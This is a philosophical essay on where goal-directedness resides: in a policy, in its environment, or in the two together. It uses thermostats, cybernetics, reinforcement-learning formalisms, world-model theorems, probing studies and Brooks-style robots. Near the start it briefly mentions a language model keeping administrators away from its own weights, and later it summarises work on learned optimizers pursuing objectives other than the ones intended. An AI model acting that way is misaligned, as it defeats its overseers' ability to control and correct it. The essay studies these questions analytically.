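# Where goal-directedness resides: the policy, the environment, or the two together

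## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees is among the simplest machines that people describe as having a goal. It switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer, so the temperature stays near 20 through cold nights and opened windows. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers call such behavior goal-directed, meaning that it tends to reach a certain outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbance. They dispute which thing has the goal. It could be the device alone, or the device together with its heater and room, since the device can't regulate temperature without them. Or the goal might come from the person describing the setup, who finds it convenient to talk that way.

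The dispute matters in practice for AI research. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the example of a language model acting to keep administrators away from its own weights. A researcher who suspects this could watch what the model does or search its internal states for something that looks like the goal. Each method relies on an assumption about where a goal would be.

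### Persistence and plasticity

Persistence and plasticity are the usual evidence that something is goal-directed. Persistence means returning to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity means reaching the goal from different starting points. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The noise of a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, but it swings back toward the target ship once the whales have gone. It also finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

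Lee and McShea turn the two marks into measurements. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance an entity is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. Their plasticity score is how much a longer starting distance lengthens the entity's path, compared with the path of an entity that goes straight to the goal. They computed both scores for bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and for a person following a heat gradient. The scores come in degrees and seem partly independent, and Lee and McShea set no cut-off for counting something as goal-directed. Someone has to specify the goal before calculating either score.

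After a disturbance, the temperature of a heated house returns to 20 degrees, while the thermostat on the wall stays where it is. The marks of goal-directedness therefore apply, slightly oddly, to the temperature, and Lee and McShea accordingly say that the heating and cooling system makes the *temperature's* behavior goal-directed.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the two marks their best-known formal statement, which Tugby reconstructs in *Teleology*. In it, a system S has parts whose condition affects whether S is in a goal state G. One of these parts may change in a way that would push S out of G if the others stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" toward G if the others change in response, so that S stays in G or moves back toward it. Changes in the environment E can also disturb S. The wider the range of changes S can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.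 Nagel's stock example was mammals' blood, which stays about 90 percent water. After a long drink, the kidneys draw water out of the blood faster and the muscles release less into it.

A marble in a bowl also passes this test, since it rolls back to the bottom when pushed from any side. To exclude the marble, Nagel added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because, when it is disconnected from the engine, any spread of its arms is compatible with any engine speed. The marble does not, because the laws of motion tie together the forces that displace it and those that restore it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers several readings of this condition and finds a counterexample or a flaw in each. One of his cases is a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet. Two independent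 forces, gravity and magnetism, bring it back to rest, yet it seems no more goal-directed than it would be without the magnet.

Others accept that the marble counts as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call the ball in the bowl goal-directed to a minimal degree. Whether or not the marble counts, persistence and plasticity are better treated as symptoms of goal-directedness than as its definition. A tester can observe them without having settled what has the goal.

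### The cybernetic account of purpose

An older proposal looked for what produces the symptoms. It came out of the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short essay the two men wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

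Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, begin with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and study only what goes into it and what comes out. They call active behavior purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, and they call its purpose intrinsic, but they deny that all machines qualify. A clock doesn't, because it runs in an orderly way but toward no final state. A gun doesn't either. It may serve its owner's purpose, but anyone can fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how it works.

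The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word "teleological" only for behavior controlled this way. They also describe how this control can fail. A machine that chases a moving light may correct too hard and overshoot, then correct even harder in the other direction, so that its swings keep getting wider. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass of water to the mouth.

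There are two well-known objections. Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959, as Lee and McShea recount, that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which can't have sent signals back to the searchers because neither exists. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but that the essential thing is an internal program that starts the process and encodes where it should end, as Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

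The 1943 essay is also unclear about *where* purpose is. It describes purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as aimed at a goal, which seems to make purpose depend on the interpreter. But it also calls the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, which seems to place purpose in the torpedo itself. The steering, in turn, depends on "signals from the goal", which come from outside the torpedo. Later readers disagree on how to classify the account. Lee and McShea group it with theories of internal mechanism, while Tugby calls its approach behavioristic.

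### Policy, environment and the line between them

In a thermostat's feedback loop, the signal goes out to the heater, through the air of the room, and back to the sensor. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, has exact names for the parts of such a loop.

A *policy* is the full rule that maps everything a system has sensed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The *environment* is everything outside the chosen boundary that receives those actions and returns the system's sensor inputs. In the notation of *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible histories of actions and observations. The agent is a function $\lambda: \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$ from histories to probabilities over actions, and the environment is a function $e: \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A}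 \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$ from a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation. The paper makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy. A household thermostat's policy might turn the heater on below 19.5 degrees, turn it off above 20.5, and in between leave it as the last reading outside that band set it. Because the in-between rule depends on earlier readings, the policy has to be defined over histories and not just the current reading.

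Some policies take a goal as an additional input, so the same agent acts differently depending on which goal someone requests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) calls these policies goal-conditioned. A thermostat with a dial is a simple example.

A policy specifies what a system does but not how. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Philip Agre and Ian Horswill treat a policy as a model of an agent's behavior, not of the processes that cause it. A lookup table and an elaborate planner could have the same policy, even if only the planner contains a state that represents the outcome.

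The *boundary* is the line an analyst draws between agent and environment, and it need not follow a robot's casing or an animal's skin. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to its environment, as do an animal's muscles. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions happen at the muscles, at the pedals and wheel, where the tires meet the road, or in the choice of destination, and whether anything besides convenience favors one answer.

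The same rule puts the reward outside the agent, even when a circuit inside the robot's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. So the most widely used formalism for goal-seeking machines places the signal that defines the goal in the environment. This is a modeling decision rather than a theory of goals, but it shows that the everyday phrase "the agent's goal" leaves open where the goal resides.

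The policy and the environment together form a *coupled system*, in which each drives the other. Agre and Horswill describe the simplest form of this cycle, in which the policy maps the environment's state to an action, the action moves the environment to a new state, and the process repeats. The coupled system can behave in ways that no one could predict from the policy alone. For example, if someone mistakenly wires the thermostat's output to an air conditioner, the same rule that held the room at 20 will chill it further whenever it gets cold.

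### The agent outside its world

Most formal work nevertheless treats the agent as separate from its environment, connected to it only by inputs and outputs. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

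The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and picks actions with high expected reward under those probabilities. No computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent is a different and more powerful kind of thing than anything it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant therefore call AIXI and Alexei "dualistic", after the old doctrine that mind and matter are different substances. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates AIXI's dualism in its fixed policy. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can change the rule that determines those responses.

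Real agents are more like Emmy, the second character in *Embedded Agency*, who is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Being part of the world causes problems even for AIXI, the ideal learner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments the first one considers, so the usual performance guarantees no longer apply.

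The dualistic picture makes it easy to credit goals to a policy, because the boundary between policy and environment is fixed in advance and nothing that happens in the environment changes the policy. Either assumption may be false for an embedded agent. Even the thermostat is embedded, since sunlight can warm its sensor and a tenant with a screwdriver can change its rule.

### Three questions in one

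"Where does goal-directedness reside?" sounds like a single question, but people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

One question is what causes the behavior. The thermostat's switch, the heater and the rate at which the walls lose heat all help keep the room at 20 degrees. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a common idea in this field is that a goal is whatever causes the behavior we associate with having it. They suggest that researchers should question the assumption that the cause is an internal goal.

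Another question is what would make the sentence "the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees" true. Tugby asks this about goal-directed behavior in general. Okasha adds the possibility that such sentences are not literally true. In that case, they might be a human habit that science should drop, or a fiction worth keeping because it helps biologists think.

The remaining question is what a tester must know to attribute goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures it by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well it could do if it fully used its capabilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0, so a weak model that does its best can score 1 even if it often fails. To compute the score, the tester needs the task and an estimate of the model's capabilities, neither of which is part of the policy.

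Mayr held that an internal program makes a process goal-directed. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, yet people reliably judge which processes have goals. Okasha points out that this objection confuses the truth question (what makes something goal-directed) with the evidence question (how we can tell). Mayr could be right about the first even if everyone answers the second by watching the process.

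So someone can answer each question differently without contradicting themselves. They could hold that the whole loop causes the room's steady temperature, that the thermostat's rule alone makes it true that the device aims at 20 degrees, and that a tester still has to find out what the output wire is connected to.

Five answers to the question of where goals reside have serious defenders. The first puts goals inside the policy, so that the system's own rule, or the internal states that carry it out, determine what its goals are. The second places them in the coupled system of agent and environment. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) defines success over the joint states of the two, which can be worked out exactly for a thermostat and its room. The third comes from enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies. They ground goals in self-maintenance,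 in which a system keeps up the conditions of its own existence, and Barandiaran and Rama extend that idea to behavior in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. Fourth, Babcock and McShea hold that the environment directs the system, as the earth's magnetic field directs a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched, although the turtle needs its inner mechanisms to follow the field. Fifth, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) hold in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system has a goal only relative to choices an observer has already made, since otherwise even a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees could pass for one that wants the room at 20.

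## The view that goals are inside the policy

People attribute goals to the agent because of cases like the homing torpedo. When the torpedo drifts off course and swings back toward a ship, something inside it makes it turn. If it is moved from the Atlantic to the Pacific, it will chase ships there too, so the behavior moves with the torpedo rather than staying with the ocean. Rajcic and Søgaard describe this as the prevailing view among researchers who study goals in AI, but they think it is a mistake.

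Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the view an influential form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't optimizing for anything, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

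Hubinger and colleagues argue for looking inside the network on causal grounds. The programmers' objective shapes a neural network during training but has no further effect on what it does afterward. If the network is an optimizer, its actions come from whatever objective it ended up with, which may not be the one the programmers wrote. They compare this loosely to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children.

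A cause inside the agent also stays with it when its environment changes. Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and in every training maze the door happens to be red. They then put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may head for the doors or for the red objects. Its behavior in the training mazes is consistent with both, so which it heads for must depend on what training left in the agent.

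By this strict definition, a thermostat has no objective because it doesn't search through anything. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a coherent objective. A less strict internalist, as people who place goals inside the agent might be called, could require only a *goal representation*, an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps cause the actions that bring it about. The setting on a thermostat's dial might qualify.

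### Behavior or structure

The claim that goals are inside the policy can mean that the policy itself determines the goal, so a lookup table and a planner with the same policy have the same goal. It can also mean that the goal depends on the mechanism that carries out the policy, in which case their goals may differ. AI safety researchers have argued about this at length.

The argument for defining goal-directedness by behavior is that what people want to know about an AI system, such as whether it is safe and whether it is useful enough to compete with other designs, depends only on what the system does. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally safe, so they should count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a gigantic lookup table. On this view, internal structure helps researchers work out how goal-directed a system is, but it doesn't define goal-directedness.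 *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* adds that even a purely structural definition would have to constrain how the system behaves, because people worry about a certain range of behaviors.

Defenders of the structural view answer with an analogy to anger. Anger helps predict whether someone will throw a punch, but boxers punch without being angry, and an angry person may just go to bed. Defining anger by its behavior would miss much of it, such as fantasies of punching someone. They think goals, like anger, are causes of behavior. Even if only behavior makes a system dangerous, it doesn't follow that its causes must be defined by behavior.

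Their best example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players. Its value network is a neural network that estimates who will win from a given board position. The full program combines this network with a search through many possible continuations of the game, and picks moves that do well in many of them. The value network also plays very good Go without the search. It would be hard to tell from the moves alone which of the two was playing, but knowing how each one works could help predict its move in a position nobody had seen it face.

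This is a good reason to look inside, but it doesn't quite show that a goal is something more than behavior. The full program and the lone network have different policies, because they would choose different moves in some positions. An observer with a complete list of those choices could tell them apart without looking inside either one. Nobody has such a list, and the defenders of structure think it unwise to base a concept on infinite lookup tables that no one will ever encounter. It also isn't obvious that the two have different goals, since both contain an estimate of who is winning and the difference is that the lone network doesn't search.

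*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a cleaner example of systems that behave the same way but work differently. A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine that reads symbols and moves between states. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic one it may lead to several. A deterministic automaton can emulate a nondeterministic one, in which case its behavior is nondeterministic even though its mechanism is deterministic.

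A structural difference between two systems with the same policy starts to matter for goals when someone alters the systems. An engineer could redirect a planner by changing the one state that represents its target, but would have to rewrite a lookup table entry by entry. The structural view distinguishes the two, which seems a real advantage since developers keep retraining AI systems.

### What a capable policy must contain

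If an agent's goals are inside it, it presumably also has some knowledge of how to reach them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents of a certain kind must have such knowledge. The paper presents the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behavior doesn't need explicit internal models.

The theorem assumes an environment that has finitely many states and that the agent fully observes. Each action in each state leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two actions. The agent is goal-conditioned, like the thermostat with a dial. Each goal is an instruction to bring about some state now, next or eventually, or several such instructions combined in sequence or with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to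 either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues then assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They assume nothing about how it was built or trained. They show that the agent's policy alone is enough to work out a world model, which estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

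The method offers the agent bets. Say a researcher wants to estimate how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The agent gets an either-or goal: press the left button and then push the door ten times with at most $k$ openings, or press the right button and then push it ten times with more than $k$ openings. A competent agent presses the button that goes with the more likely result. The researcher repeats the question with $k$ equal to 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, a perfect agent presses the right button until $k$ reaches 7 and then switches to the left. The switching point gives an estimate of $(7-\frac{1}{2})/10 = 0.65$. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The agent never has to touch the door, because its first action shows which bet it chose.

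For a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat{P}$, the theorem guarantees

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half, a perfect agent at depth 201 gives an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, and an agent that succeeds only half as often gives one within about 0.07. Even an agent that often fails at long goals must therefore have an accurate model. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low and fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

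*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. It also shows that, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, either-or goals with just two branches are enough for the result. In the original proof, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the goal's depth.

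This result helps the internalist, but less than it might seem to. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem is also about knowledge rather than goals. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the new method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because the researcher supplies the goal, the theorem can't show that the agent has one of its own.

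### The exemption for immediate goals

Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Even a perfect myopic agent need not contain any world model, because it only has to pick the best action for each target, and that choice does not determine the probability of reaching the target. If every action has the same effect, for instance, any choice is optimal whether that probability is 0, 1 or anything in between, so no method could recover it from the policy.

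Many simple reactive systems work like this, responding to the current reading without considering later steps. They also tend to serve a single goal, whereas the main theorem assumes an agent that can handle many goals on request. A single goal can be distant and still demand very little of the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives an example with five positions in a row, where each attempted step may fail and leave the agent where it was. The rule "step toward the middle" is certain to get the agent to the middle eventually, from any position and for any failure rate below 100 percent. This agent shows plasticity and persistence, but its rule is the same whether steps fail rarely or nearly always, so nobody could infer the failure rate from it.

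Similarly, a thermostat can use the same rule to keep a drafty cottage and a well-insulated flat near 20 degrees, without any estimate of how fast either one loses heat. So the theorem gives internalists a strong argument about versatile agents but almost no argument about thermostats. If a thermostat has a goal inside it, the reason must be something other than a need to model the room.

### Scoring networks for goal-directedness

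The theorem doesn't show how to find goals, but other researchers have looked for signs of goal-directedness in networks directly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the idea that a goal-directed policy should do nearly as well as possible on many reward functions, especially sparse ones. Sparse reward functions reward only a few states, so doing well on them requires looking far ahead.

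They generate policies in three ways, in increasing order of expected goal-directedness. The least goal-directed policies choose an action at random for each state. For the next group, Xu and Rivera draw a random reward for every state or transition and find a policy that is near-optimal for those rewards. For the last group they do the same with sparse rewards. A policy $\pi_0$ then gets a score that compares two of these procedures, for example

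$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

A score of 4 means that the reward procedure is four times as likely as the random procedure to produce this policy. Nobody can calculate this ratio directly, because there are far too many reward functions. Instead, Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies with each procedure and train a classifier to predict which procedure produced each policy. If the classifier assigns probability $c$ to the reward procedure, then by Bayes' rule the score is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 80 percent gives a score of 4.

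The paper gives a rough argument that myopic policies should also score low here. If one action brings a very large immediate reward, many policies that take it are optimal and differ only in what they do elsewhere. The probability is split among them, so each gets a small share.

In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for the classifiers was whether a policy stayed in place. Policies made for a reward tended to keep moving and to pass through states with many exits. The number of exits from a state is a fact about the environment, which makes it harder to claim that the measure detects something inside the policy.

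The next test used Taxi, a simple simulated game about picking up and delivering a passenger. Classifiers learned to tell sparse-reward policies from dense-reward ones, but they failed a check in which Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores should have dropped but stayed about the same. The classifiers may have been measuring how often a policy stands still.

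Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. For some copies the training signal came from every token (a word or piece of a word), and for others from only one or ten random tokens per sequence. They trained a classifier on the models' activations, the values inside a network as it processes an input, and tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier correctly ranked these copies from sparsest training signal to densest, with one-token training first, then ten-token, then full training.

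The classifier may not be detecting goals. A model that learned from one token per sequence isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that learned from all of them, and the classifier may be picking up traces of the fine-tuning method. Xu and Rivera acknowledge this risk and say there is no ground truth to check the scores against. Even a perfect score of this kind would show that a policy pursues a goal without identifying the goal.

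### The test on 1,000 networks

Rajcic and Søgaard object that searches like this assume too much. Two systems can pursue the same goal with completely different internals, which philosophers call multiple realizability, and even a single system may contain several algorithms for the same goal. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal states, would then have no consistent feature to detect.

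To show this in practice, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clusters of artificial data points, whose means and variances differed between the tasks. The clusters were always linearly separable, so training was sure to succeed. They then used linear and nonlinear probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals, and take this as one step toward the broader claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

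The result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Raw weights are hard to interpret because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but, as *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) explains, leaves the network's function unchanged. An ordinary probe treats the reordered copies as different networks. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) reports experiments on small networks that each stored one image of a handwritten digit, where the task was to name the digit from the weights. An ordinary network got 17.55 percent right, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. A network designed to ignore the order of the neurons got 85.71 percent on the same data, so the weights contained information that the ordinary network had failed to extract.

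That explanation works only if Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, because otherwise there are no hidden units to reorder. A network without hidden layers divides its inputs with a single line, and one line can often separate both pairs of clusters. Two such networks could therefore learn different tasks and end up with the same policy. An internalist would have no reason to say that these networks have different goals, so it wouldn't matter that a probe can't tell them apart.

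The networks are also an odd place to look for goals, because they only sort data points. They don't act on anything, recover from disturbances or reach an outcome by different routes. Hubinger and colleagues say that networks that classify images are, in general, like the bottle cap, because training optimized them for a task but they don't optimize for anything themselves. A large language model working as an agent differs in nearly every relevant way. It can take on many goals, including some that require long sequences of steps, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a policy for such goals has to contain a lot of information about the world. Researchers also usually probe these agents by reading activations instead of raw weights.

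The worry about multiple realizability does carry over to large models. A probe that works on one model may fail on another that pursues the same goal by other means. Xu and Rivera haven't ruled this out, since they showed that their classifier works across datasets but didn't show that it works across different kinds of models.

### The mouse and the yellow cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise an objection that would hold even if probes worked perfectly. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese in a grid but is only aware of searching for something yellow. They think the mouse can be directed toward cheese without having the whole goal in its head, just as an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. They argue that a goal is therefore partly defined by the environment, so someone who examined only the mouse's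 brain would learn that it was searching for something yellow but not that its goal was cheese.

An internalist can reply that the mouse was seeking yellow things all along. The grid, where the yellow thing happens to be cheese, helps determine whether the mouse gets fed but not what it seeks. One could test this by adding a piece of white cheese and a yellow block, much as the blue doors and red objects would test the agent in the maze. If the mouse runs to the block, its behavior in the new setting fits the prediction from "it seeks yellow things" and not the one from "it seeks cheese".

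This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why safety researchers care about internal goals: they want to know what a system will do when yellow things are not cheese. But the internalist's reply only moves the environment's contribution from the cheese to the system's sensors. Something in the mouse's brain stands for yellow only because of how the mouse's eyes connect it to yellow objects. Likewise, a position on a thermostat's dial means 20 degrees only because of how its sensor responds to heat. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the same setting will hold the room at 18.

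The reply also loses some of the support from the theorem about world models. When an agent can't observe everything, the extended theorem still holds, but only for goals about the real state of the world, which an agent can achieve without realizing it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* notes that in the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy for goals about the agent's own observations doesn't depend on how the world works. Being good at many complicated tasks involving actual cheese requires a mouse's policy to encode a good deal about its world, but being good only at seeing yellow may require much less.

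## Robots that reach goals they do not represent

A policy that serves only one simple goal can be very small. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines, now called Braitenberg vehicles. Some have two light sensors at the front, two wheels at the back, and a wire from each sensor to one of the wheels. The brighter the light on a sensor, the faster the connected wheel turns. Engineers would call this a *reactive controller*, which maps current sensor readings to actions with little or no memory, world model or plan.

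Suppose a lamp is ahead of the vehicle and to its left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 1. If the wires cross, the left sensor drives the right wheel at 3 centimeters per second and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 1 centimeter per second. The right wheel moves faster, so the vehicle turns left, toward the lamp. If the wheels are 10 centimeters apart, it turns at $(3-1)/10 = 0.2$ radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. Once the lamp is straight ahead, the readings are equal and the vehicle stops turning.

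If the wires don't cross, the left wheel runs at 3 and the right wheel at 1, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. In uniform light, both sensors might read 2, so both wheels run at 2 and the crossed vehicle drives straight.

With a single lamp in front of it, the crossed vehicle shows plasticity and persistence. It turns toward the lamp from either side, and if someone knocks it off course, the sensor readings change and it turns back. Yet nothing inside it represents reaching the lamp. Each wire carries only the current brightness at one sensor. The circuit doesn't even compute an error signal of the kind Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind, because no part of it subtracts one sensor's reading from the other's. The difference between the readings steers the vehicle only because it makes two wheels on one rigid body roll at different speeds.

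A different circuit also gets to the lamp. Its wires are uncrossed and light slows its wheels, so each wheel runs at 5 minus the reading of the sensor on its own side. With readings of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the left wheel runs at 2 and the right at 4, so this vehicle also turns left. It slows down as it approaches and stops when both sensors read 5, whereas the crossed vehicle speeds up and hits the lamp. Braitenberg deliberately used psychological words for the two vehicles, calling the crossed one aggressive and the slowing one loving.

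The vehicle also casts doubt on the claim that a policy determines its own goal. If the crossed vehicle's two sensors swap positions but each stays on its original wire, the rule from readings to wheel speeds is unchanged, but the vehicle now turns away from lamps. Sutton and Barto's convention counts sensors as part of the environment, so the same policy seeks light before the swap and avoids it afterward. An internalist can instead draw the boundary around the whole vehicle, so that swapping the sensors changes the policy. That reply seems fair, but it makes the answer depend on where someone draws the boundary.

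### Brooks's layers

Braitenberg's vehicles were a thought experiment, but Rodney Brooks began building real robots in a similar spirit at MIT in 1984. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the earlier robots he was reacting against. Robots such as Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned inside the model and only then moved. They were extremely slow, even in rooms that engineers had prepared for them. Another robot of this type, the Stanford Cart, failed when shadows moved with the sun and confused its estimate of its position. Brooks, whose slogan was "The world is its own best model," wanted robots to keep consulting their sensors instead of a model.

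He called his design the subsumption architecture. An engineer begins with a complete robot that does one simple thing, such as not bumping into people. Its controller is a network of small machines, each with a few internal states, that send each other small numbers over fixed wires. The numbers have no built-in meaning, and their effect depends on how the engineer designed the sender and the receiver. The engineer tests the robot in an ordinary office, where people walk through and furniture gets moved, and fixes what goes wrong.

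Next, the engineer leaves that network in place and adds a second layer on top, such as one that makes the robot head somewhere. The old layer keeps running, so the new one doesn't need its own method for avoiding chairs. Where the two layers would send conflicting commands, the engineer sets a priority by letting a signal from one module replace another module's input or block its output. The engineer can then add more layers in the same way. No module holds a model of the whole world or decides what the robot as a whole should do.

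Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, had a lower layer that used sonar to keep it away from people and walls. An upper layer chose a place to go and steered the robot toward it, so even Allen was not purely reactive. Brooks thought it important that both layers were made of the same sort of parts, with no obvious division between a part that reacted and a part that pursued goals.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, criticizes Brooks but gives an example of how a creature's wiring can look like choice. He imagines an insect that eats sugar and lives among slow predators. It has separate modules for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping short. When something looms in front of it, the stopping module's signal overrides the others. No module predicts what any action would lead to, and the insect's preferences among its activities are built into its wiring. Yet it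 sometimes feeds and sometimes flees, as if it were choosing between goals.

### Herbert and the soda cans

One of these robots was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory. Its task was to wander around an office, find a soda can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. According to *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, Connell's 1989 report, over 40 independent behaviors running on 24 processors controlled the robot. Brooks adds that Herbert could keep no internal state for longer than three seconds and that the behaviors could not send each other messages. Each behavior took input from sensors and sent commands to a fixed-priority network that drove the motors.

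The behaviors coordinated through the world instead. One of them used a laser scanner to find shapes like soda cans and drove Herbert until its arm lined up with the can. It sent the arm no signal that a can was ready. The arm's behaviors monitored the rotation of the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The arm's own sensors then guided the hand until there was a finger on either side of the can. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered a reflex that closed the hand. The same reflex closed the hand if a person put a can in it.

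Herbert navigated by rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". The distance between its fingers determined which of two sets of rules it followed, one for searching when its hand was empty and one for returning home when it held a can. Herbert therefore didn't need to record which half of the errand it was on. If someone had taken the can away during the return trip, Herbert would presumably have gone back to searching.

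Brooks reports that Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. It did the whole errand, from setting out to returning with a can, in one final demonstration. Brooks blames the hardware for the lack of further full runs, since chips worked loose on average at least every 15 minutes or so. There is therefore good evidence that Herbert could do each part of the errand, but little that it could dependably do them all in sequence.

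Still, Herbert is a serious problem for the view that a multi-step errand requires a goal representation. The finger reading helps cause the right actions, but it represents that something is in the hand now. Brooks's description of the design includes nothing that represents the can being home.

### What Brooks rejected

Brooks rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine". He also rejected traditional representations, in which symbols in a central store stand one by one for objects in the world. He allowed partial models, in which a layer tracks only the aspects of the world that matter to its own task. People often summarize him as saying that robots need no representations at all, a criticism he calls invalid.

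Brooks says that systems like Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built, can have goals, plans and expectations without central or symbolic representations. Toto wandered around offices following walls and recorded each landmark, such as a corridor, in a small unit of its network. Links connected the units for neighboring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the unit for that place. The activation spread from unit to unit, adding up the length of the path. When it reached the unit for Toto's present location, it indicated the direction of the shortest route.

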